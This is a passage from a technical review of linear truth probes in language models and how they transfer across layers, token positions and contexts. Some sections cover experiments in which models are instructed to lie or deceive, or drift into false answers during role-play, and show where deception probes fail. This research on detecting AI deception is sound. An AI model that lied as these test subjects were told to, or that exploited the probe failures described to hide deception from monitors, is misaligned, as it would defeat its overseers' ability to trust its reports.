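Chauhan and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They swapped the activation at the first full stop between two puzzles, for example one that begins "Dave is nice." and one that begins "Ben is purple.", and asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the full stop holds a summary of the sentence, the model should answer as though it had read the other sentence. In GPT-2, the rate of such answers peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was about 20% at most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4. In both models, the effect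 of swapping the words of the sentence fell sharply by layer 4, which is consistent with the information having moved from the words to the full stop.

In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect at any layer. Swapping the words worked only at early layers, as in the other two models, so the information leaves the words but apparently doesn't pass through the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window, or its training on a larger model's outputs, might explain the difference. Their puzzles contain no sentiment, so Gemma might still store sentiment at commas. But an experimenter can't assume that a probe will find a summary at the punctuation in every model.

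## Truth probes across layers and at the end of the sentence

Most truth probes read the activation at the full stop that ends a statement. The practice goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 models store information about whether a statement is true. Later studies found that the layer matters as much as the token. At some layers, a probe that perfectly separates true from false simple statements ranks false negations of those statements above true ones.

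### How patching led to the full stop

Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct answer is FALSE. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time. For each copy, they measured how far the model's preference moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

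In LLaMA-2-13B, copying had a strong effect in three regions of the grid. The first was at the city's name, where the activation probably encodes which city the statement is about. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activation already encodes the answer, since the unembedding matrix turns it into words such as "true". The third was at the statement's last word and its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model stores the statement's truth. They trained their probes at the full stop, in layer 15 of 40, the deepest layer in this region. When they used the last word instead, the main directions of variation sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

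Patching alone can't separate truth from other information about the city, so Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations in this region along a probe's direction. They trained the probe on statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Its direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the shift moved the model's answers for false statements 85% of the way to its answers for true ones, and its answers for true statements 97% of the way to its answers for false ones. With a logistic regression probe of similar accuracy, the figures were only 33% and 52%.

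However, a strong effect on the answer does not prove that a direction encodes truth. A direction trained to tell likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text moved the answers by 70% and 54%, although it was a poor truth probe. In the Spanish statements, truth correlates strongly with the probability of the text (r = 0.95), so a direction that encodes probability can be mistaken for a truth direction.

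Even within one model, whether the full stop is a useful position to probe can depend on the statement's topic. LLaMA-2-70B gathered information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

### What a probe can read without the full stop

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini points out that the full stop gives a clean baseline, because its vector at layer 0 is the same in every sentence, so all scores are tied and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

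Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and a probe can use the word's identity. This leak is small, with layer-0 AUROC averaging 0.534 across six models (range 0.480 to 0.549). Vicidomini puts the sampling error for 250 pairs at about 0.022, and averaging over the six models reduces it only a little if they were all tested on the same pairs.

The choice of last token more clearly affected how many directions the truth signal seemed to occupy. Vicidomini compared a single axis, the main direction along which the two sentences of a pair differ, with a probe that could use every dimension. With the full stop, the probe's AUROC was 0.094 higher on average. Without it, the gap shrank to 0.016, which Vicidomini attributes to the axis picking up the answer word itself.

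A leak of this kind could be more misleading in a transfer test than in a native one. The answer word's embedding can persist at its own token, so a probe that relied on the word could work across many layers without detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by drawing the wrong countries for their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so the country's name alone barely predicts the label.

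### Negated facts and the inverted early probes

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers nine tasks in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
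| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece, with six cities listed |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

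The researchers trained a new probe at each layer on the final full stop, after subtracting the layer's mean. Native AUROC was almost perfect by the early to middle layers for single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts and counts of two cities. The truth signal appeared in much later layers for longer counts and for arithmetic. The model can check a count of two cities by looking up two facts, which may be why the results for that task resemble those for simple recall.

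The single-fact probes mentioned earlier ranked negated facts backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, with an AUROC near 0, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers. This test moved probes between tasks at a fixed layer, but it shows that probes from different layers detect different things, even though their native scores are equally high.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same change in plots of LLaMA-2-13B activations. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements was reversed when the statements were negated. Deeper in the model, the directions for plain and negated statements were at right angles, and later they were aligned. They suggest that early layers encode something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects association would therefore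 classify plain statements correctly but get negated ones wrong.

A little algebra shows how this produces a rotation. Let g be the part of the class difference that encodes truth and p the part that encodes association. The difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements is g + p for plain facts and g − p for negated ones. If g and p are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

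cos = (|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

It is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when both parts are equally strong and close to 1 when truth dominates. As the relative strength of g and p changes with depth, the best probe for plain facts turns from p towards g, even if neither g nor p changes direction. An experimenter who looked only at the probe's weights would see a rotation.

The formula also explains why it helps to train on statements and their negations together. The average of g + p and g − p is g, so association cancels out. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained this way generalised better, mainly because they did better on other negated statements.

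### A revision of the two-dimensional account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had explained the failure on negated facts with two directions. One, which corresponds to g, separates true from false statements regardless of wording. The other, which corresponds to p, reverses when the sentence contains "not", and they linked it to polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). They concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, but they analysed only layer 12.

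*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traces both directions through the model. The table shows the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains. It also gives the cosine from the formula above, assuming the shares are proportional to |g|² and |p|².

| Layer | General truth direction | Polarity-dependent direction | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 | −0.58 |
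| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | Larger share | Declining | Above 0 |

At layer 7, a probe with a native separation of 6 would have a separation of about −3.5 on negated facts and an AUROC below 0.01, which fits the measured values. The two directions happen to be equally strong at layer 12. The researchers conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth. This limits the earlier account but doesn't refute it, since both directions exist and both are needed at layer 12.

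The inversion also occurs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Vicidomini fitted an axis on plain facts at layer 14 of 28, the best layer for such facts. The axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general truth direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The inversion lasts until at least halfway through this model, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it ends about a third of the way through. Choosing a layer by its native score on plain facts does not prevent the inversion.

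The cosine between Vicidomini's directions for plain and negated statements was −0.415. If both kinds of statement are equally easy to probe, the simple cosine rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated facts. The measured AUROC was 0.079, a stronger inversion. The scores of moved preference probes were also more closely related than their cosines implied, although that relation was positive.

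### Moving one truth probe between layers

Few studies appear to include a matrix showing the accuracy of a truth probe trained at one layer and tested at others. Truth studies usually refit the probe at each layer and then test it on changes in topic, wording or instructions. The closest measurement in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* is the cosine similarity between probes from every pair of layers. For the simpler factual tasks, probes from early layers point in different directions, but the probes become more similar to one another after a sharp change in the middle layers. They converge less for longer counting and arithmetic tasks.

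These cosines resemble those of the preference probes in Gemma-3-27B, which transferred well within the late block. Truth probes might also transfer well there, but the cosines alone don't determine the transfer scores. An early-layer probe mostly detects association. If association remains readable in late layers, the probe could score well there on plain facts and still label negated statements backwards. A useful transfer matrix would therefore test each probe on both plain and negated statements.

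Vicidomini measured how much each layer's output contributes along a truth axis fitted elsewhere. This is closely related to transfer because these contributions are the terms w(l)·F(k) that determine a moved probe's score. Vicidomini measured each layer's attention part separately from its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In most of the models, attention outputs in later layers moved true and false statements apart along the earlier axis, while feed-forward outputs moved them together. At the main truth layers of four Qwen and Llama models, the separation between true and false statements in the feed-forward output ranged from −0.41 to −1.43 along an axis fitted just before the feed-forward step.

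To test whether this writing erases truth, Vicidomini removed only the component of the feed-forward output along the axis. Later AUROC on a fixed axis rose in 17 of 18 tests, but by only 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The feed-forward output therefore does erase some truth information, but too little to explain most of the decline.

Much of that decline would appear even if the probe were refitted at each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC of a refitted axis fell from 0.793 at the best layer to 0.712 three layers later. In Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 0.691 to 0.551. So if a probe moved from Llama's best layer scored 0.55 three layers later, little of the drop would be due to the move itself. These figures come from obscure facts, only about a third of which the two models could reproduce. The decline may be smaller for facts that a model knows well.

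### Prompts that ask for a lie or a judgement

Truth probes can also invert in late layers because the model has been told to lie. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B either to answer honestly or to lie about whether statements were true. For each instruction, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. These two difference vectors were roughly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the late layers. The pattern held for most of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie.

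*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports a similar failure when probes are moved between instructions. The researchers trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token under one instruction and tested them under the other. In early-middle layers, a fair number of probes reached 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many had very low accuracy, in some cases 10%. Natarajan et al. (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a more complete inversion in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe fitted in one context and tested in another scored 0.000 at layers 18 to 21, and 0.056 by layer 32. Like the Llama and Gemma tests on negated facts, these experiments compare conditions within a layer rather than moving a probe between layers.

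A simple explanation is that late layers encode the answer the model is about to give. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instruction, so it always answered "true" to a true statement in the honest condition and "false" in the lying one. A direction that encoded the answer would therefore have to reverse between the two conditions. They also found a similar rotation in a spatial task, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. This fits the explanation, because the answer in that task can also be the opposite of what the prompt states directly.

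Yang and colleagues tested the link between the truth direction and behaviour by patching attention heads. When they copied the average outputs of a few middle-layer heads from the lying runs into the honest runs, both the answers and the truth direction shifted towards those of the lying runs. Copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They interpret this as evidence that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but not as proof that the rotation produces the lie.

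Even a neutral request to judge a statement changes the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that begin "Is the following correct?" and end with "Answer:". For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the two sets of directions were almost perpendicular. The researchers attribute this to the instruction, but their controls suggest that the token position plays a large part. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. When they dropped the word "Answer", so that the probe again read the statement's own full stop, the directions were closely aligned with those for bare statements. The wording also matters somewhat, because prompts that ended in "Answer:" but didn't ask for a judgement changed the direction less.

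### Verdicts before the claim is complete

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to training probes on the last token. A statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." has no truth value until the word "Japan". But when they applied a difference-of-means probe, trained on last tokens, to every token of example sentences in Llama-3-8B, it made confident predictions on words such as "the", "city" and "of". In one example, the probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, then classified it as true at the question mark of a question that followed. In real text, where the ends of claims aren't marked, a user could not tell which prediction to trust.

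These verdicts show that the probe doesn't transfer to other tokens, but not that it fails at the full stop. Training a probe only on full stops doesn't calibrate its cutoff for "city". If the average activation at "city" lies far along the probe's direction, the probe will give a confident verdict there whether the sentence turns out to be true or false. This threshold shift between token positions can't be detected with AUROC at "city", because the true and false versions of the sentence are still identical at that point.

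Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a method called sAwMIL, which learns from all the tokens of a statement. Training has three stages:

1. A linear classifier learns from whole statements, each treated as a set of token vectors. A positive label means only that at least one token in the set carries the signal.
2. The method relabels the tokens. A token counts as positive only if it has one of the highest scores and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Japan". All other tokens count as negative.
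3. An ordinary linear probe learns from the relabelled tokens.

The researchers train separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities, and combine the probes' scores. They also use conformal prediction, which sets score limits from held-out examples so the combined probe can abstain when a score doesn't clearly support one label.

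The researchers compared the methods in 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. sAwMIL did better than a three-class probe trained on last tokens in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. In this comparison, however, the last-token probe scored every token and the highest score decided the label, so one misleadingly high score could mislabel a sentence. If a probe gives such scores to 5% of tokens, independently of one another, it does so at least once in about 40% of ten-token sentences. When the last-token probe scored only the last token, it performed about as well as sAwMIL on familiar topics, although sAwMIL still generalised better to new ones.

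sAwMIL gives no verdict on early words partly because its training labels every token before the claim is complete as negative. This is a sensible way to teach a probe where not to give a verdict, but it requires training statements in which the experimenter knows where the claim is completed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend reading truth at that point, which is usually the answer word. There a probe can use the word's identity, a problem that reading at the full stop avoids. Repeating the layer-0 control with sAwMIL would show how much this matters.

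### Truth directions in different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that truth probes often fail when the task changes. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Because the labels describe the model's own answers rather than statements supplied by others, the probes may detect the model's uncertainty as well as truth.

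Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA and NQ, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so calling the probes "orthogonal" would overstate how different they are. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, but cosine explained only 35% of the variation in transfer.

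Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each task from the other six. They trained one probe on all six datasets and built another from the best weighted sum of the six datasets' directions, but neither matched a probe trained on the task itself. A non-linear probe trained on the same six datasets did no better than the linear one.

They repeated the experiments at two token positions, the stop token that ends the answer and the token just before it, and at two depths, the last layer and three quarters of the way through the model. The pattern was similar in each case, but they trained separate probes for each position and did not test probes from one position on the other.

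Probes for the truth of given statements have generalised more widely. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The probes correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained on single arithmetic operations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, and 1.0 when the prompts asked for a judgement.

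More varied training data also seem to help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) for the finding that probes generalise better after training on more than 40 datasets. It also cites *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) for the finding that probes transfer well across simple logical changes but less well to harder question sets. The six training datasets in the experiments by Azizian and colleagues may have been too few, or the correctness of a model's own answers may be harder to capture with one direction. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations by using both kinds of label on the same questions.

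Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counts of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts of five, while a probe trained on counts of five reached 0.82. Even probes trained and tested on the same list length did worse with three cities than with two, because the model could no longer rely on checking two separate facts.

The layer at which a probe generalises best also varies. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) took probes trained on plain and negated facts and tested them on fourteen new datasets, including statements joined by "and" or "or". In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than on the simple templates. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of a probe that modelled polarity separately levelled off from layer 21, while that of plain logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer. Comparing tasks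 at one fixed layer can therefore make them seem to use different directions when they only become readable at different layers. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, simple facts are already easy to read, but even a probe trained and tested on single arithmetic operations has an AUROC of only about 0.65.

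## Moving a probe from one token position to another

Each token position in a transformer has its own residual stream, which starts from that token's embedding and is updated at every layer. Moving a probe to another position therefore applies it to a different stream, whereas moving it between layers applies it to an earlier or later state of the same one. The probe's accuracy may change because the new position lacks the information, encodes it differently, or comes at a point in the text where the correct answer has changed.

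### How position differs from depth

The vector at a token is the sum of its embedding e, the attention outputs A(k) of the layers below, and the outputs M(k) of their feed-forward parts. A probe brought in from another token gives it the score

s = w·e + Σ w·A(k) + Σ w·M(k) + b

Of these terms, only the attention outputs bring in information from other tokens.

The token embedding e stays the same when a probe moves between layers, but it usually changes when the probe moves between tokens. If the new token is a comma in every sentence, its dot product with the probe's weights, w·e, is constant and shifts the threshold. If the new token is a different word each time, w·e varies and adds noise, or correlates with the label if some words occur mostly in one class.

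Probe accuracy can depend a lot on the token position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish short-term from long-term choices. Their best native accuracy was about 93% at the prompt's final newline, which is identical in every example, and 99.2% at the last token of the choice. The vector between the two classes was also almost 12 times as long at the choice token (30.30 against 2.62). Some of this advantage may come from the choice's last word, which the probe can read directly.

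Information also takes several layers to travel between tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token, such as "table", into pieces such as "ta" and "ble". They looked for the layer at which the last piece comes to represent the whole word. When they copied the attention output at layer 1 (counting from zero) from a word the model had put together well into one it had not, this closed 53% of the gap between the two. Copying at layer 0 had no effect, because the last piece had not yet received anything from the piece before it. In five-piece words, each middle piece passed information on over two or three layers, and did so about one layer later than the piece before it. The first layer at which a probe can work therefore depends on the token's distance from the source of the information.

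The number of layers needed for reconstruction also depends on the architecture. Busigin and Pinter found that reconstruction took one to five layers in the six models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to relative positions, and five to ten layers in the five models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

By the middle of a model, the answer may depend on information copied to later tokens. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and swapped internal states between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. From mid-depth onward, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change in the model's answers, while swapping those at the text itself did not. A probe on the text's own tokens might still detect authorship, but the answer would no longer depend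 on the states at those tokens.

Even the general statistics of activations change along a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rises steadily with position. A probe trained near the start of a text may therefore be affected near the end by variation that was absent from its training data.

### Three kinds of failure

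Training a new probe at the new token helps to explain why the old one fails there.

| Cause | New probe, original labels | Moved probe, original labels | Moved probe, updated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent information | Chance | Chance | No better |
| Different encoding | Good | Poor, possibly inverted | No better |
| Changed answer | Can be good | Poor, possibly inverted | Good |

Information can be missing at a token position because the words that determine it come later, as with the truth of an unfinished statement, or because it was present and then disappeared. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes probes that predict the tokens near a given position in two Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token name, information about the preceding tokens fades in the early layers.

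When a probe's answer changes, the probe can seem to have failed because the experimenter's labels are out of date, as with the negated sentiment words in GPT-2. That change happened within a single token, but in a longer text, a later sentence can also change an earlier conclusion and leave its label out of date.

A threshold shift can accompany any of these causes or occur alone. It does not affect AUROC when all test examples come from the same position, but it can when the test mixes positions, because the shift can differ between positions.

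### Probes tested away from their training token

No published experiment on a transformer language model seems to have trained probes at every token position and tested each one at every position. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives one of the clearest partial results. The experimenters trained probes to detect deception that a prompt asked for and deception that the model produced unasked. They read activations either at the last token of the prompt or at the tokens of the response. The table shows accuracy at five layers.

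| Trained on | Tested on | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Spontaneous, prompt | Spontaneous, prompt | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| Instructed, prompt | Spontaneous, response | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

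In the second row, the information seems to be absent. Before the model starts its response, a native probe can barely predict spontaneous deception, perhaps because nothing in the prompt determines whether it will occur.

Only the third row reports a probe moved between positions. At layers 20 and 25 the moved probe scores exactly 0.500, while a native probe reaches about 0.92. By layer 35 the moved probe comes within 0.06 of the native one. This could mean that the prompt and the response encode deception differently in the middle layers and more similarly later on. But a probe also scores 0.500 when it gives every response the same label, so a threshold shift might explain the failure, and AUROC would show whether it does. The kind of deception also changes along with the position. The last row suggests that this change alone lowers accuracy only slightly, but that row tests the change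 in the opposite direction.

Other experiments apply a probe trained on the last token to every token of a text and keep the highest score. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), this ranked texts less well than reading the last token alone. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), a safety probe used this way flagged every harmful prompt and every harmless control. These results could occur even if the probe ranks texts well at most tokens, because a single common word that scores high in every text would determine the maximum.

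Probes for the correctness of generated code did better. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that they performed somewhat worse when the token position was not fixed, but were still useful. They worked best late in the response, where they nearly matched the best probes for a single fixed position.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) maps probe accuracy by token position for two models that reason before they use a tool. AUROC was high before the reasoning began, dipped when the reasoning was about 5% to 10% complete, and then recovered. Such a map doesn't necessarily test transfer, so these results don't show that one fixed probe would work at every position.

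Another problem with pooling positions is that a probe may learn where a token is instead of what it encodes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this in probes that predict whether patching an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising which ones are early. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which left only the position to learn from. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

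Comparing models also requires care because the same offset from the end of a prompt can land on different kinds of token. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that the marker opening the assistant's turn is several tokens long in Llama and shorter in Gemma.

### Who did what to whom

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, compared how well probes generalise at two positions, but did not move a probe from one to the other. Their probes classified a given person in a sentence as the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted upon. For example, the doctor is the agent in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and the patient in "The lawyer treated the doctor". The main experiment used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and 2,400 sentences per model, balanced so that word order didn't reveal the role.

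At the last token of the sentence, probes trained and tested on the same pairs were 97.5% to 98.9% accurate in the three models. When the researchers trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at that token fell to between 28% and 32%, depending on which part of the activation the probe read. In the same test at the token of the person in question, probes that read the full residual stream were 59.4% to 64.4% accurate.

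Dawlah and colleagues attribute the inversion at the end of the sentence to the probing setup, since the inversion appeared in every part of the activation they tried. The scores for one small part of the residual stream also support this explanation, because they were 0.320 in all three models. Models with different weights are unlikely to agree so closely unless the sentences or the test procedure largely determine the result.

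The labels may be part of the problem. At "doctor", the label describes the role of the token the probe is reading. The last token has to encode who did what to whom, and a probe trained there can succeed by learning that "doctor" rather than "nurse" is the agent. Learning this doesn't help with a driver and a passenger, because nothing at the last token marks which of them the label refers to. This would explain a chance-level score on a new pair, but not a score below chance.

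The scores at the person's own token are more impressive than they look. When the doctor comes first, "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to "doctor", so the vector there can't contain the role. If this holds for every sentence type in the set, a probe must guess on half of the sentences and can't exceed 0.75 overall. A score of 0.644 would then mean about 0.79 on the sentences where the role is knowable:

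(0.50 + 0.79) / 2 ≈ 0.644

The probes were also trained on only two pairs and may have overfitted to them. In one model, a random 16-dimensional slice of the activation transferred better (0.713) than the full vector (0.594), which suggests overfitting.

Probes sometimes generalise better at the end of the sentence. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes at the critical word, where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, with probes at its end. The probes at the end transferred to more types of grammatical error. The most general signal plausibly appears at different positions for grammaticality and for roles, because grammaticality is a property of the whole sentence and a role is a property of one person in it.

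### The same word in isolation and in context

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether a direction fitted on isolated words still works on words in ordinary text. They measured how closely the vector at a split word's last piece matched the vector of the unsplit word near the end of the model. The fifths of words with the closest and poorest matches formed the two classes, and the direction was the difference between the class means. They fitted directions to isolated words and to words in Wikipedia sentences, and tested them on words not used for fitting.

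At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the direction fitted on isolated words had an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 on words in sentences. At deeper layers, directions fitted on isolated words became less and less accurate on words in sentences, while directions fitted on sentences stayed accurate, so the information is still present but encoded differently. Busigin and Pinter attribute this change to context. At layer 2, the vector for a word's last piece contains little information from the preceding words, so it resembles the vector for an isolated word.

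They describe the early match as close in all twelve models they tested, with the isolated direction's two scores differing by at most 0.04 (median 0.004). By the stricter comparison with a direction fitted on sentences, which had an AUROC of 0.97 in Llama-2-7B, the isolated direction scored 0.06 lower in that model. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, isolated directions scored only about 0.75 to 0.80 on isolated words, while those fitted on sentences exceeded 0.95. In these two models, the isolated direction must therefore fall at least 0.1 short of the one fitted on sentences, even at the early layer.

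Probes can instead transfer better to a new context at later layers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes at the last token of plain statements and tested them on statements inside a chat message. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes performed at chance at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained on chat messages. The average score also changed, so the original cutoff would have been misleading even at layer 56.

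In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations before a true completion and before a false one, at the last token of the prompt. They computed this difference vector with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and found that the two vectors agreed best in the middle of the network. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vectors were nearly perpendicular until about layer 9 and closest in direction around layer 15. In later layers the angle between them mostly stayed the same, but in three of the four models it grew again on two datasets, one of which consisted of passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

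The right angle in the early layers is weak evidence of a different encoding. Adarsh and colleagues computed one vector per statement, and if a layer holds no truth signal, that vector contains only noise and irrelevant differences between the prompts. Two such vectors in thousands of dimensions could easily be close to perpendicular. Truth probes were also usually inaccurate at those layers, which a missing truth signal explains at least as well as a rotated one.

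### Factuality over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) held the kind of token constant and changed only what came before it. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", wrote each possible answer into the transcript in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, then placed the questions at various points in a conversation and applied the same probe.

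They summarised the scores φ as a margin, where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the non-factual one:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

This measure handles two problems that arise when a probe is moved along a text. Subtracting the two answers' scores removes any shift that the conversation adds to both. The words "Yes" and "No" may also score differently regardless of the question, but "Yes" is the factual answer to half of the questions, so this difference roughly cancels in the sum. A negative margin therefore means that the probe ranks non-factual answers above factual ones.

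A short prompt made the probe rank false answers to science questions above true ones. In the prompt, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two questions with wrong answers followed. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had learned which answer was expected rather than which was true. For the later experiments, they added opposite-day examples with their factual labels to the training data to find a direction that this prompt doesn't reverse.

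The new direction still flipped in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's own answers followed the same pattern:

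| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The cells show the share of answers that match the researchers' labels. The labels for consciousness are debatable because the researchers classified a denial of experience as factual. The same reversal appeared on the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous.

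Probes could detect factuality starting about a third of the way through the model, around layers 24 to 26, and the flip was present from there on with only moderate variation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may follow long contexts less well.

Several controls narrow down the cause. Gemma 3 27B had not written either conversation, but the result was similar for a similar conversation that it did write. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and a story about a conscious language model changed it much less than the conversations did. Apparently, reading about a topic is not enough, and the model has to appear as a speaker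 who holds the view.

One more exchange partly undid the effect. The user said that the chakra conversation had been an evaluation, and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the factual side but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

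### Drift or a record of a changed answer

The flip could be representational drift, meaning that the model now encodes factuality differently. It could also mean that the direction still represents the same thing, but the model, in its current role, treats a different answer as right.

The stability of the general facts is strong evidence against simple drift, because the probe is applied to them at the same layer and kind of token, and after the same conversation, as the claims about chakras. If the factuality direction had reversed, it would have reversed for facts about sound in a vacuum too. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. The argument between two models fits this well, because a change in underlying knowledge would be unlikely to reverse each time the speaker changed.

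This leaves open whether the model still encodes the original answer somewhere else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates that it can. In its experiments, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

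AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

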